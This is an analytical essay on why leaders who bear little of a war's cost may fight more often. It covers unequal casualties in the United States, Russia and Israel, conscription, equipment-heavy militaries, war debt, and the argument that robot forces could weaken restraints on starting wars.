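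Baliga and colleagues conclude that if leaders of limited democracies are less biased than dictators, Jackson and Morelli's model would wrongly predict fewer wars for limited democracies than for dictatorships. But those leaders may be more biased. A dictator who owns most of his country may have a bias close to 1. The leader of a limited democracy may own little and still be able to give most of the spoils to the officers and landowners who keep him in power, so his bias could be higher than that of a dictator or the leader of a full democracy. This would reconcile the model with the evidence, but only by assuming the bias needed to fit it. Jackson and Morelli's account of strategic delegation further weakens the link between regime type and bias, since citizens of a democracy may deliberately choose a biased leader.

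### Measuring political bias

To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate B before a crisis for both countries in the dispute. They would need to know what share of his country's losses each leader would bear, including property, taxes and the risk to his family and career, and what share of any gains he would receive. For a monarch, crown accounts might show how much plunder or tribute went to him and how much to the treasury. An elected leader's gains are mostly political, so researchers would have to value a second term in the same units as a province won in war.

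No published estimate of B for an actual leader seems to exist. The nearest substitute is probably McGuirk and colleagues' rough estimate of how much private stakes matter. To their knowledge, their study is the first to support Jackson and Morelli's idea with a natural experiment. They treat a legislator's vote as a weighted average of voters' preferences, the party's position, and the legislator's own ideology and private interest. Steven Levitt had earlier estimated the party's weight at about 0.13. Having a draft-age son changes votes by about 9 points and belonging to the president's party changes them by 11, so private interest gets a weight of about 0.13 × 9/11, or 0.11.

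McGuirk and colleagues call this calculation coarse. It measures how strongly legislators respond to a private stake, not B, which is the size of the stake in winning relative to the stake in losing. Having a son at risk also changes only the losses, so a comparable study of the gains would need politicians who, by chance, stood to profit from a war.

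## Unequal casualties and public support for war

Few wartime leaders have a child at the front, so most feel a war's deaths through lost votes or protests. If the dead come mainly from groups whose anger a leader can ignore, his cost share λ can be low even in a democracy whose citizens hate losing soldiers.

### Measuring the casualty gap

The casualty gap is the difference in war deaths between richer and poorer communities, or between other social groups. The US Department of Defense does not release the income or schooling of individual soldiers who die. In *Invisible Inequality* (2016), the political scientist Douglas Kriner and the law professor Francis Shen worked around this by matching American casualties since the Second World War to their home counties. They then compared each county's casualty rate with its income and education in the census. For Iraq and Afghanistan, they could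 use towns instead of counties.

For each war up to Vietnam, they compared average family income, in 2000 prices, between the quarter of counties with the highest death rates and all other counties.

| War | Income gap between low-casualty and high-casualty communities | Wounded per death |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | No significant gap | 1.65 |
| Korea | $5,500 | 1.9 |
| Vietnam | $8,200 | 2.6 |
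| Iraq and Afghanistan | More than $11,000 | 7.2 and 7.6 |

The evidence that an income gap has existed since Korea is stronger than the evidence that it has grown. For Iraq and Afghanistan, Kriner and Shen compared the 700 towns with the highest death rates with towns that had lost nobody. Leaving out the towns in between probably makes the gap for those wars look larger. Real family incomes in the United States also more than doubled between 1950 and 2000, so the gap may not have grown as a share of income. The end of conscription cannot have created the gap, because it opened in Korea and Vietnam, when the United States still had a draft.

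A gap between communities also doesn't prove a gap between individuals, because the soldiers who die from a poor county could be its better-off residents. Kriner and Shen acknowledge this but report that their other analyses also point to a gap between individuals. They cite a study by Andrea Asoni and colleagues, who found little sign of economic differences in individual records of military service after 2001. But those records show who joined, and the army sends only some recruits into combat.

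Kriner and Shen think that enlistment and job assignment both contribute to the casualty gap between richer and poorer communities. Poorer young people are more likely to enlist, because military pay and training compare better with their civilian options. The army then tests recruits' skills and tends to give those with fewer skills the more dangerous jobs. Consistent with this, death rates fall more steeply with a community's wealth among infantry and enlisted soldiers than among officers and other troops. An army that mirrored the population could still have a casualty gap because of how it assigned jobs.

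The wounded follow a similar pattern. The poorest three tenths of American communities had 4,573 wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the richest three tenths had 2,995. The very poorest tenth had fewer than the tenths just above it, probably because fewer of its young people met the army's entry standards.

### From deaths to opinion

The oldest account of how casualties affect public opinion uses the national total. In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. Support fell as much when casualties rose from 1,000 to 10,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000, because people react strongly to early losses and then get used to them.

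If people react this way to deaths in their own town, a leader loses less support when deaths are unevenly distributed. Suppose that ten equally large towns lose 100 soldiers between them, and that support in each town falls by 15 points for every tenfold increase in its deaths, starting from the first. If each town loses 10 soldiers, support falls by 15 points everywhere. If five towns lose 18 each and the other five lose 2 each, support falls by about 19 points in the first group and 4.5 in the second, or less than 12 on average. Mueller fitted his rule to the whole country, so this is only an illustration, but the same would happen with any reaction that weakens as losses mount.

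Local deaths seem to reduce political support for a war. David Karol and Edward Miguel compared American states in the 2004 presidential election and estimated that casualties in Iraq lost George W. Bush nearly 2% of the national vote. Kriner and Shen coded more than 7,500 speeches about the Iraq War in the House of Representatives. According to PoliSciData, a teaching site that summarizes their 2014 article, criticism rose with casualties among members of both parties, and Democrats from districts with many dead voted against the war more often than other Democrats. In *The Casualty Gap* (2010), however, Kriner and Shen argue that the Deep South is less likely than other regions to turn against a war because of local deaths, and they connect this with the region's memory of the Civil War.

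In *Ties to the Dead* (2008), Scott Gartner found that Americans who knew somebody killed in Iraq or in the attacks of September 11 were more likely to disapprove of President Bush. Few Americans knew someone killed in Iraq, where about 4,400 American service members died. If each of them knew 600 people, at most 2.6 million Americans, or about 1% of adults, knew one of the dead. About 400,000 Americans died in the Second World War, and the same calculation gives 240 million acquaintances, more than the country's population at the time.

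### Success and party cues

Other researchers doubt that public support depends on the number of deaths. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans tolerate losses when they expect to win. They found that people's willingness to accept more deaths in Iraq depended on whether they thought the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they thought it would succeed. On this account, a leader who loses many soldiers can keep public support as long as he seems to be winning.

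Adam Berinsky, in *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), argued that most people know too little about a war to weigh its costs and benefits, so they take their position from politicians they trust. The public stays united when the parties agree, however many soldiers die, and splits along party lines when they disagree. In 2004 he asked Americans how many soldiers had died in Iraq, then told some of them the correct number. Those he told supported the war about as much as the others.

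Both accounts fit the results of a 2011 poll in which Kriner and Shen asked 1,010 Americans whether the Americans killed in Iraq and Afghanistan came more from poorer parts of the country, more from richer parts, or equally from both. 45% answered "equally" and about as many answered "poorer". Among Republicans, 57% thought that the losses were equal, compared with 30% of Democrats. People's party predicted their answer to this factual question better than anything else did.

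The rival accounts still leave room for deaths to matter indirectly. In March 2014, Kriner and Shen gave 337 people recruited online different casualty figures for Afghanistan, or none, and asked whether the war had been successful. Of those given no figure, 50% said it had been. The share was 44% among those told only that 2,312 Americans had died and 59% among those told only that 17,674 had been wounded. Raising the wounded figure to 217,674 by including brain injuries and psychological wounds gave almost the same result as the lower figure. When people saw both the larger wounded figure and the number of deaths, the share was again 44%.

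The groups had fewer than 70 people each, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but news of deaths lowered expectations of success. If people infer from deaths that a war is going badly, then deaths reduce support partly by lowering expected success. The House speeches suggest that deaths also reduce support through party cues, since politicians whose districts lost soldiers became more critical, and their voters heard them. A leader can still weaken both effects by claiming progress and keeping his party united.

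People reacted to deaths and ignored wounds. In this century's wars, better battlefield medicine has saved many soldiers who would have died of their wounds in earlier wars, so the public reacts to a smaller part of the harm than it once did.

### Telling people that losses are unequal

Kriner and Shen tested whether people care who dies in a war as well as how many. In September 2007, when about 3,700 Americans had died in Iraq, they ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey. They told one group that many of the dead came from disadvantaged communities and told a control group nothing about how the losses were distributed. In the first group, 62% called the war a mistake, compared with 56% of the control group. Another group, told that the losses fell equally on rich and poor, answered about the same as the control group, which suggests that many people assume equal losses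 unless told otherwise.

In a second experiment, in 2009, participants were asked how many American deaths they would accept in each of four future missions. All of them first learned how many Americans had died in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and some also learned that poor communities had suffered higher death rates in most of these wars. Those who learned about the inequality accepted fewer deaths to stabilize a democratic government in Liberia, to end Iran's nuclear program and to kill or capture al-Qaeda members in Somalia. Their answers about stopping ethnic cleansing in Darfur did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers. Learning about the inequality had a stronger effect in places that had lost many soldiers in Iraq. Kriner and Shen (2013), in *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity*, conclude that Americans care about the distribution of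 the dead as well as their number.

Six percentage points is a modest effect, but it came from a sentence or two, more than four years into the war, when most people had made up their minds about it. Kriner and Shen think a sustained national debate would have reduced support much more, but this is doubtful because nobody argued the other side in the experiment. In a real debate, supporters of the war would reply that soldiers volunteer, and many people already see it that way. In a 2015 survey of 314 people, 65% of those who believed in a casualty gap thought that soldiers enlist only for economic reasons, compared with 30% of those who denied the gap. Party would probably matter as well. According to Peace Science Digest, a later study by Kriner and Shen found that party affiliation affects how people respond to a draft and to concerns about unequal sacrifice.

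The reviewer of their 2010 book in The Nation (*Unequal Sacrifice*) doubted that the public would act even if it knew about the casualty gap. He called their faith in open discussion "touching but profoundly naïve". He argued that Americans may regret the gap but will not exert themselves to close it, because deaths change minds mainly when they are close to home, and the communities that suffer most of the deaths have the least influence.

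### Who has a voice

Unequal losses make a leader more willing to fight only if he responds less to the losses of the people who suffer most of them. Suppose he feels 70% of any loss in the better-connected half of the country and 30% of any loss in the other half. If the halves lose equally, his cost share is 0.50. If the other half suffers 60% of the losses, which is roughly the share of the American wounded who came from poorer communities, his cost share is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. If that half suffers 95% of the losses, it is 0.32. A leader who responded equally to both halves would have a cost share of 0.50 however the losses were divided.

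On these numbers, the American casualty gap narrows the bargaining range by only 8%, much less than a leader's general insulation from war does. A leader who also ignored the weaker group's other losses, such as land lost to the enemy, but kept his full share of the gains would also have a higher political bias.

*Sending the poor to die (and paying for it)* (Waging Nonviolence, 2010) quotes Kriner and Shen's finding that people in poor and less educated communities take less part in politics. But Kriner and Shen also found that members of Congress responded to deaths in their districts. Every American district has a seat in Congress, whether or not its residents give money or write letters, which may limit how far a leader can ignore them. This limit is much weaker where elections are not competitive.

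### Russia's losses in Ukraine

Russia publishes no total for its dead in Ukraine. Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, and the BBC's Russian service have been working with volunteers to compile a list of the dead from obituaries, relatives' posts and photographs of graves. The list reached 290,012 names in November 2026, according to La Opinión's *500,000 muertos* (2026). That month, hackers gave journalists millions of death records they had taken from Rosstat, the state statistics agency. The BBC found 490,334 military deaths in the records, and matches for 90% of the names on its list. Rosstat denies that protected data leaked.

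Even the larger figure is incomplete, because the authorities can take months or years to register a missing soldier's death. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) therefore includes a statistical estimate of unregistered deaths, which puts the total at around 700,000 by September 2026. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000*, Mediazona documented more than 160,000 soldiers as missing and later found fewer than 10% of them alive, which is one reason to take the estimate seriously.

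Russia's losses are far more uneven than American ones. In May 2025, the list of identified dead included 120 for every 10,000 men in Tuva, a poor republic on the Mongolian border, 91 in neighboring Buryatia, and 3 in Moscow (Protz 2025, *Over 110,000 Russian soldiers killed in war identified, most from poor regions*). Fakti.bg's *Russia's secrets laid bare*, a summary of the BBC's later analysis, gives a ratio of 20 to 25 between the worst-hit Siberian regions and the two largest cities. The true ratio could be higher, because families in small, poor Siberian communities may keep quiet about a death for fear of the authorities (UA.News, *Researchers identify more than 285,000 dead Russian servicemen*). The leaked records cannot settle this, because about half of the war deaths after mid-2024 have no region listed.

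However, the regions with the highest death rates account for only a small share of the dead. By the end of October 2026, the list held 14,036 names from Buryatia, Tuva and the neighboring Zabaykalsky region, according to NV's *В трех регионах РФ каждый третий умерший мужчина*. That is about 5% of the list, from regions with less than 2% of the population. Moscow and St Petersburg have about 13% of the population but only 5,867 names, or 2% of the list. The low losses in these two cities probably matter more to the Kremlin than the high losses in Siberia, because large protests in Moscow or St Petersburg would threaten it most.

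Personal ties to the dead differ just as much. If deaths missing from the list are distributed like those on it, and each person knows 600 others from the same region, the average resident of Buryatia knows about six of the registered dead, while about one in four Moscow residents knows any.

Researchers disagree about whether poverty or ethnicity explains Russia's unequal casualties in Ukraine. In *Ethnic and regional inequalities in Russian military fatalities in Ukraine*, Bessudnov (2023) analyzed the names of more than 20,000 soldiers killed up to April 2023. Buryats and Tuvans were overrepresented, but the ethnic differences became much smaller once he took regional economic differences into account. He concluded that economic inequality between regions seems to drive the ethnic differences. In an early analysis, Lenton had found that a region's share of non-Russians explained its deaths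 better than its wealth did.

Bessudnov's data cover more of the war, and evidence from other regions supports him. Protz cites a demographer who says that Dagestan, Ingushetia, Tatarstan and Bashkortostan, which also have large minorities, lose two to three times fewer men in proportion than Buryatia and Tuva. But averages for whole regions can hide losses among very small peoples. Maria Vyushkova, a Buryat researcher interviewed in The Moscow Times' *2 Years Into Ukraine War, Russia’s Ethnic Minorities Disproportionately Killed in Battle*, says the small indigenous peoples of the north are in the worst situation. The leader's cost share depends less on the cause of the unequal losses than on how much these groups can punish him for them, and neither poor Siberians nor small minorities have much influence in Moscow.

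The way Russia recruits also keeps losses away from influential people. The Kyiv Independent's *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* reports that the 242,747 dead on the list in late August 2026 included more than 88,600 volunteers, 26,600 recruited prisoners and 20,000 mobilized men. The figure for mobilized men is too low, because recent obituaries often leave out how a man was recruited. Prisoners make up at least a tenth of the named dead, and Russian law does not let convicted prisoners vote. In Tuva, prisoners were almost a quarter of the dead in 2025.

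Volunteers enlist largely for the money. In July 2024, the federal signing bonus rose to 400,000 rubles, and Moscow's city government was offering 1.9 million of its own. The same offer attracts more men where wages are low. Protz reports another explanation from BBC journalists, that the men most willing to go come from places where life expectancy is already low and feel they have nothing to lose.

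Officers' share of confirmed Russian deaths has also fallen, from as much as 10% at the start of the invasion to 2–3% by November 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Almost 283,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*. Recruited infantry had taken over the most dangerous work. This is a much harsher form of the sorting that Kriner and Shen describe in the American army.

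### What Russian polls can show

Since March 2022, about three quarters of Russians or more have usually told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they support the actions of their armed forces in Ukraine. If these answers are sincere, hundreds of thousands of deaths have hardly changed public opinion. But people who criticize the war in public risk fines and prison, so some respondents presumably lie and others refuse to answer.

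In April 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used a list experiment to try to measure how many people were lying about supporting the war. They showed some respondents a few harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same list plus a statement supporting the war. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who support the war, without any respondent revealing an opinion about it. This method put support at 53%, compared with 68% when people were asked directly.

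A list experiment with an online sample in the war's second month suggests that fear inflated support by about 15 points at the time. List experiments are imprecise, so this estimate should not be used to correct later polls. The word "support" is also ambiguous. In August 2025, nearly 80% of Levada's respondents supported the armed forces, and about two thirds wanted peace talks. Many people seem to use the question about the armed forces to express loyalty. Trends in answers to the same question are probably more reliable than the levels, as long as the danger of answering does not change much.

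One change in the polls does fit the idea that the distribution of losses matters. In September 2022, Putin ordered the mobilization of 300,000 reservists, which exposed families who had thought themselves safe. His approval in Levada's polls fell from 83% to 77% within a month, protests broke out in several cities, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Afterwards the government recruited mainly by offering bonuses and drawing on prisons, and approval recovered although many more soldiers died in the following years. But the mobilization came just after a defeat near Kharkiv, so Gelpi and his colleagues could attribute part of the fall to lower hopes of winning.

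Russia therefore shows that heavy losses and high declared support can coexist, but not why. Possible reasons include the uneven distribution of deaths, state control of television and fear of punishment. Fear also protects the leader, because opposition that citizens hide does no political damage, however much they suffer.

### Israel as a contrast

Israel is a small country with a broad draft and a free press, so its losses reach more of the public. In February 1997, two helicopters carrying troops to Israeli-occupied southern Lebanon collided, killing 73 soldiers. Mothers of soldiers then founded the Four Mothers movement to demand a withdrawal. Ehud Barak promised one in his 1999 election campaign, and the army left in May 2000. In most years of the occupation, Israel had lost one or two dozen soldiers in combat in Lebanon. Few Israelis still expected to win there, which may also have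 weakened support for staying.

Israel has a casualty gap too. In *Israel's Death Hierarchy* (2012), the sociologist Yagil Levy argues that after the 1982 Lebanon war the secular middle class became less willing to lose its sons, and that the burden moved toward religious and poorer groups. Most ultra-Orthodox men have avoided military service. This minority has a great deal of influence, since the coalition that Benjamin Netanyahu formed in December 2022 depended on two ultra-Orthodox parties for 18 of its 64 seats.

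In polls during 2025, around 70% of Israelis favored ending the war in Gaza in return for the remaining hostages. The fighting continued until a ceasefire that October. Israelis had shared the losses widely and could say what they thought, but Netanyahu depended more on his coalition than on majority opinion, and some of his partners threatened to bring down the government if he ended the war.

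## Volunteer armies, expensive weapons and war debt

Leaders can also arrange a war so that most voters hardly feel it. They can pay volunteers to fight, buy machines to do part of the soldiers' work, and borrow the money for both. The country still bears the burden, but in a different form or at a later date. A volunteer army replaces the burden on conscripts with a wage bill, expensive weapons replace deaths with taxes, and debt postpones the taxes. Leaders care about how much of the burden still reaches the pivotal voter, whose support turns a minority into a majority.

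### Paying soldiers or drafting them

In 2006 the American congressman Charles Rangel called for a return of the draft. He argued that the government would never have invaded Iraq if members of Congress and the administration had expected young people from their own communities to fight. In 1970, however, the commission that studied ending the draft had expected governments to apply the same criteria to using a volunteer force as to using one that included conscripts.

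Warren (2010) shows in *Volunteer Militaries, The Draft, and Support for War* that a draft can even raise support for war. Suppose a country of 100 citizens needs 10 soldiers, and serving would cost any citizen 50 in danger and lost earnings. The state has to pay each volunteer 50, so every citizen pays 5 in tax. All citizens support the war if it is worth 8 to each of them, and none do if it is worth 3.

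If the state instead drafts 10 people by lot and pays them nothing, the other 90 bear none of the soldiers' costs, so they support the war even if it is worth only 3 to each of them. The 10 draftees oppose it in both cases. Under a draft, 90% of people therefore support a war that is worth 300 to the country and costs it 500. If a simple majority can start a war, the country with a draft fights more wars. If starting a war requires near-unanimous support, the 10 draftees can block even the worthwhile war, and the country with volunteers fights more. Warren reaches the same conclusions for populations in which people's gains and costs vary.

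The example assumes that voters know whether they are safe. Before the state draws lots, each citizen has a one-in-ten chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 5, so the two systems look the same to him. Warren suggests thinking of the draft in terms of age, since most voters are too old for it. A draft can restrain a majority only if enough older voters fear for someone close to them, as legislators with draft-age sons seem to have done.

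### The draft and public opinion

Most surveys suggest that voters dislike wars fought with draftees. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) ran an experiment on how recruitment affects whether Americans think a war is worth fighting. Conscription lowered support in several settings, and they attributed the effect to self-interest.

The Vietnam draft lottery let researchers test how a real danger of being drafted affected men's political views. On December 1, 1969, the US government randomly assigned a number from 1 to 366 to each possible birthday, and men with low numbers would be drafted first. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied college-educated men who were then about 22. According to their abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011), men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than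 men with high numbers. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had favored as teenagers. Military service did not account for these changes, so the threat of the draft was enough to cause them.

Traces of the effect remained in interviews in the 1990s, but legislators' opposition to the draft faded soon after their sons grew too old for it. The lottery's effect may have lasted longer because it reached men at an age when political views are still forming. However, men of draft age are a small part of the electorate, so their opposition matters mainly if others share it.

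Later experiments cast doubt on whether the wider public objects out of self-interest. *Citizens to Soldiers* (Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner, 2022) compared reactions to a volunteer force, conscription and a call-up of the reserves. Conscription lowered support, but calling up reservists did not, although it should also affect more families and signal a larger war. People who expected more casualties supported the mission less, but whether they expected to be personally affected made no difference. Blankshain and colleagues suspect that norms play a role, and one may be that the state should not force people to fight.

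Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. The prospect of reinstating the draft reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans. Democrats' support fell less when the draft would make sacrifice more equal. If Democrats had been thinking mainly of their own families, a draft that spread the danger more widely should have worried more of them, so their answers fit a concern for fairness better.

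### Conscript armies and disputes

If a draft makes the public more reluctant to fight, countries with conscription should start fewer conflicts. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, tested this in 177 states between 1816 and 2011. He examined how each country's recruitment system and the share of its population under arms were related to the militarized disputes it started the following year, controlling for lasting differences between countries and factors such as alliances, neighbors and recent wars.

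Conscription had no clear effect once he accounted for army size. His model gives the United States in 2011 a 22% chance of starting a dispute that involves the use of force. With a draft and nothing else changed, the chance is 24.5%, but the margins of error are far wider than the difference. Among democracies, where voters should matter most, conscription was associated with more disputes when all kinds were counted together.

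Margulies found that conscription weakens the link between large armies and the use of force. With 10% of the population in uniform, his model predicts a 97% chance that a country with a volunteer army will start a forceful dispute, and less than 25% for one with a conscript army. But no country has ever put that many people under arms with volunteers alone, so the 97% figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The two systems differ only when about 4% or more of the population is in uniform, and more than 97% of the observations are at 3% or below.

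Earlier studies disagree. Margulies reports that Jeffrey Pickering and others found conscript armies more likely to start conflicts. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James found in 2003 that countries with conscription were more likely to go to war, but in 2008 they found that two countries were less likely to fight each other if both had it. Margulies objects that if a country's own voters were the restraint, how the enemy recruited soldiers would not matter. But in Jackson and Morelli's model, restraint on both sides can prevent wars that restraint on one side would not, which weakens this objection.

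Results on casualties are just as mixed. Joseph Vasquez found in 2005 that democracies with conscript armies lost fewer soldiers than those with volunteer armies, which would make sense if politicians protected the sons of influential families. Margulies cites other studies that found the opposite relationship or none.

A draft may not prevent conflict, in part because it makes soldiers cheap. A government that can order men to serve for low pay can maintain a larger army, and Warren's 90 undrafted citizens have no wage bill to object to. Volunteers are expensive to recruit and train, so a leader may be more careful with them. Countries that expect trouble are also more likely to adopt conscription, as Israel and North Korea have, so the cross-national evidence cannot show that a draft causes disputes, though it makes a strong restraining effect unlikely.

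A draft also reaches fewer people than its critics and supporters often assume. Denmark conscripts 6.5% of the men in each age group. During the Vietnam War, more than 57% of eligible American men legally avoided service, and draftees made up about a fifth of the draft-age people who served.

Governments can use exemptions to shield the voters they most need. Atkinson et al. found that death rates in Vietnam were 32% higher for counties with uncompetitive elections than for counties with competitive ones. After the lottery took away much of the government's control over whom it drafted, the gap closed and total casualties fell sharply. They conclude that the government changed its strategy because it could no longer protect valuable voters. The fall in casualties is weaker evidence for this than the closing gap, because President Nixon had already begun withdrawing troops in the summer of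 1969 and casualties would probably have fallen anyway.

### Machines and the median voter

In *Democratic Militarism*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley applies Kant's argument to citizens. He argues that ordinary voters can be as eager for war as any despot if someone else pays for it.

Caverley's theory starts from majority rule. If voters differ mainly in how much military power they want, the winning policy is the one the median voter prefers. Because a few people earn a great deal, this voter earns less than the average. Under a flat or progressive income tax, she therefore pays less than an equal share of the defense budget but gets the same security as everyone else. Caverley takes this part of his theory from the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, who used it to explain why majorities vote for redistribution.

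He then adds the choice of weapons. The state can tax the rich more than other people, but it can't easily make them bear more of the deaths. If it fights with aircraft and armor, more of the war's cost is money, so the median voter's share falls. Suppose a war costs 0.10 per citizen, as in the earlier bargaining example, and deaths affect all citizens equally. If the median voter earns 50 and the average income is 90, she pays 56% of the average tax bill under a proportional tax.

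| How the country fights | Cost in deaths | Cost in money | Median voter's cost share (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly with soldiers | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Mostly with machines | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Mostly with machines, median income a third of the average | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

She should therefore be willing to accept wars with smaller gains or worse odds than would be good for the country, which is another case of moral hazard.

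A lower cost share alone leaves room for a deal, but there may be none if the voter bears all losses in proportion to her income and shares equally in whatever the country wins. Her political bias is then 90/50, or 1.8. In Jackson and Morelli's main example, two equally matched countries with such voters could not reach a deal, because the room for one would be about −9. Caverley does not draw this conclusion, and his model does not include bargaining between the two sides.

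The theory also predicts that democracies will fight some wars badly. Defeating an insurgency usually takes many soldiers who know the local population, but voters prefer bombing, which risks fewer of their own soldiers' lives. Caverley reports that democracies won 62% of large wars between states, compared with 40% for other states, but only 47% of their campaigns against insurgencies abroad, compared with 58%. During the American "surge" in Iraq, coalition personnel rose by 28%, while the number of munitions dropped from aircraft rose by 746%.

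His most direct evidence comes from surveys. In 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to favor higher military spending. Poorer Americans and Israelis were also more willing to use force, and Israelis who thought their household spending was below average were less willing to give up territory for peace. He also found that democracies with equipment-heavy armies were more likely to try to change the status quo by force, a pattern that did not hold for non-democracies.

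These surveys support the theory only if poorer people are more hawkish because they pay less. Poorer people may also differ in education, in national feeling or in how many of their relatives depend on the army for work. Caverley's polls on Vietnam show that voters also consider other people's losses. In 1967, 44% of Americans said the war had affected their lives, and more of these mentioned inflation than casualties. But when asked what troubled them about the war, 31% of respondents named casualties or killing and 7% named its rising cost. Voters who care about other people's deaths have a reason to prefer machines to soldiers even if they pay their full share of the taxes.

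Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, raise the more basic objection that Meltzer and Richard's theory has done poorly in studies of other kinds of spending. This is partly because payroll and sales taxes fall heavily on ordinary earners and partly because the rich can influence policy in ways other than voting. Caverley replies that voters may treat defense more like insurance than like a transfer from the rich, and that the US federal tax system is among the most progressive in the world. He also concedes that the most unequal democracies are less aggressive than moderately unequal ones. He suggests, among other explanations, that the median voter in the most unequal democracies may be too poor to accept even a small tax. That is plausible, but he calls such explanations ad hoc, and they make the theory harder to refute.

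Elizabeth Saunders, another member of the roundtable, doubts that voters demand war, because they mostly follow politicians, as Berinsky argued. Caverley distinguishes a weak version of his theory, in which insulated voters merely let leaders do as they like, from a strong version, in which those voters push for force. Saunders finds the weak version more plausible, and the evidence seems to favor it. She notes that President Kennedy tried to fight a counterinsurgency war in Vietnam, although Caverley says voters wanted something else.

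Caverley answers that even if leaders start the process, they must keep voters content, and machines make this easier. That is enough to support the argument about leaders who bear little of war's cost, because a president who already wants a war can go ahead without enthusiastic voters as long as they feel too little of the cost to stop him. The effect of replacing soldiers with machines altogether is a separate question.

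### Borrowing

Taxes still reach the median voter, even if the rich pay most of them. Adam Smith thought that governments avoided raising them in wartime for this reason. He wrote, in a passage that Phenomenal World (2019) quotes, that people facing a sudden large tax increase "would soon be disgusted with the war". Borrowing lets governments avoid such a large increase. Smith added in *The Wealth of Nations* that people far from the fighting then enjoyed reading about their army's exploits in the newspapers, which compensated them for the small rise in their taxes.

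In principle, borrowing doesn't change a war's cost to a voter who counts all future taxes, including those her heirs will pay. Suppose her share is 1,000, and the state can either tax her that amount now or borrow it at 5% and charge her 50 a year in interest forever. The two cost the same if she counts every payment. If she expects to pay for only 20 years and ignores what happens afterwards, the debt costs her about 620, or about 390 if she expects to pay for 10 years. Later taxpayers, who had no vote on the war, owe the rest.

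Borrowing adds to the effect of machines. In the example above, the median voter's cost share is 0.64 when the country fights mostly with machines. It falls to about 0.48 if the state borrows the money and she counts only 20 years of payments.

Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017), in *Borrowing Support for War*, found that people in the United States and the United Kingdom support a war less when taxes rather than debt pay for it. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* puts the drop in support at around 15% and reports that it was consistent across party lines, types of conflict and both countries. In Kriner and Shen's experiment, by contrast, a draft lowered support only among Democrats.

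The result seems to conflict with a simple reading of Caverley, in which the median voter happily funds wars with other people's money. Both can be true, because his median voter pays less than the average but still pays something, and pays less for now if the government borrows. A better test would tell people who would pay the tax. If Caverley is right, a war tax on the richest tenth should reduce a leader's support much less than a tax on everybody.

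The United States fought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan with volunteers and, according to Texas National Security Review's *How Are America's Wars Financed?*, paid for them entirely by borrowing, while the Bush administration cut taxes. One of those tax cuts became law in May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq. In a 2011 Pew poll that Caverley cites, after ten years of fighting, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives.

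Sarah Kreps argues in her book *Taxing Wars* that borrowing to pay for wars has been the American norm since the Second World War, although Washington raised taxes for the Korean War. According to the summary of her explanation in The Daily Signal's *The Evolution of War Funding*, politicians need more money for defense in wartime, but voters resist higher taxes and want to keep their welfare benefits, so borrowing is the easiest choice.

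Borrowing does not always hide the cost of a war. In March 1968, more than half of Americans said that the Vietnam War had affected them personally, and half of those named inflation and taxes as the main reason. When a government borrows heavily while the economy is already at full capacity, voters can end up paying through higher prices.

Like the conscription experiments, the tax experiments are limited because they measure what people say about a hypothetical war. The draft affects opinion in such experiments, but it has no clear matching effect on how often countries start disputes. A government that needs a tax to fight may find ways to keep its supporters, as governments with conscription did through exemptions. It is still unclear whether countries that pay for wars with taxes start fewer of them.

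Debt may also affect later wars. The War Prevention Initiative reports that wars paid for with general public debt leave a country more unequal, especially when the government also cuts taxes, while direct taxes and war bonds sold to people on low and middle incomes have the opposite effect. If Caverley is right, greater inequality would mean the median voter pays a smaller share of the next war's cost. His finding about very unequal democracies suggests this would continue only up to a point.

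## Whether robot forces widen the gap between leaders and citizens

Robot forces are remotely operated or autonomous weapons that a state uses in place of soldiers exposed to enemy fire. Aircraft and armor already reduce the deaths that Caverley's median voter weighs, and robots might reduce them to almost none. A common argument holds that leaders would then use force more often, because casualties among their own soldiers restrain them, and without those casualties they would have less to lose from war.

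The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* argues that robots might make it easier for American presidents to enter conflicts, because every decision to put troops in danger hurts them politically. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to weapons guided by machine learning in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They argue that even if such weapons killed no more civilians than soldiers would, the danger of conflict would grow as the weapons improved, so better engineering could not remove it.

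### Testing the argument

Casualties restrain some leaders much more than others. Deaths in Iraq lost President Bush votes, while Russia's government has kept fighting in Ukraine despite several hundred thousand deaths. Replacing soldiers with robots will therefore probably change the decisions of elected leaders more than those of secure autocrats, whom casualties restrain less.

In the United States, deploying soldiers also triggers a legal check. Under the War Powers Resolution, passed at the end of the Vietnam War, a president must report a deployment within 48 hours and withdraw the forces if Congress refuses to authorize them beyond 60 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that a president who sends only machines might not have to involve Congress. The resolution also does not mention the CIA, which has carried out drone strikes. Robots could therefore free a president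 from this check even if voters never punished presidents for casualties.

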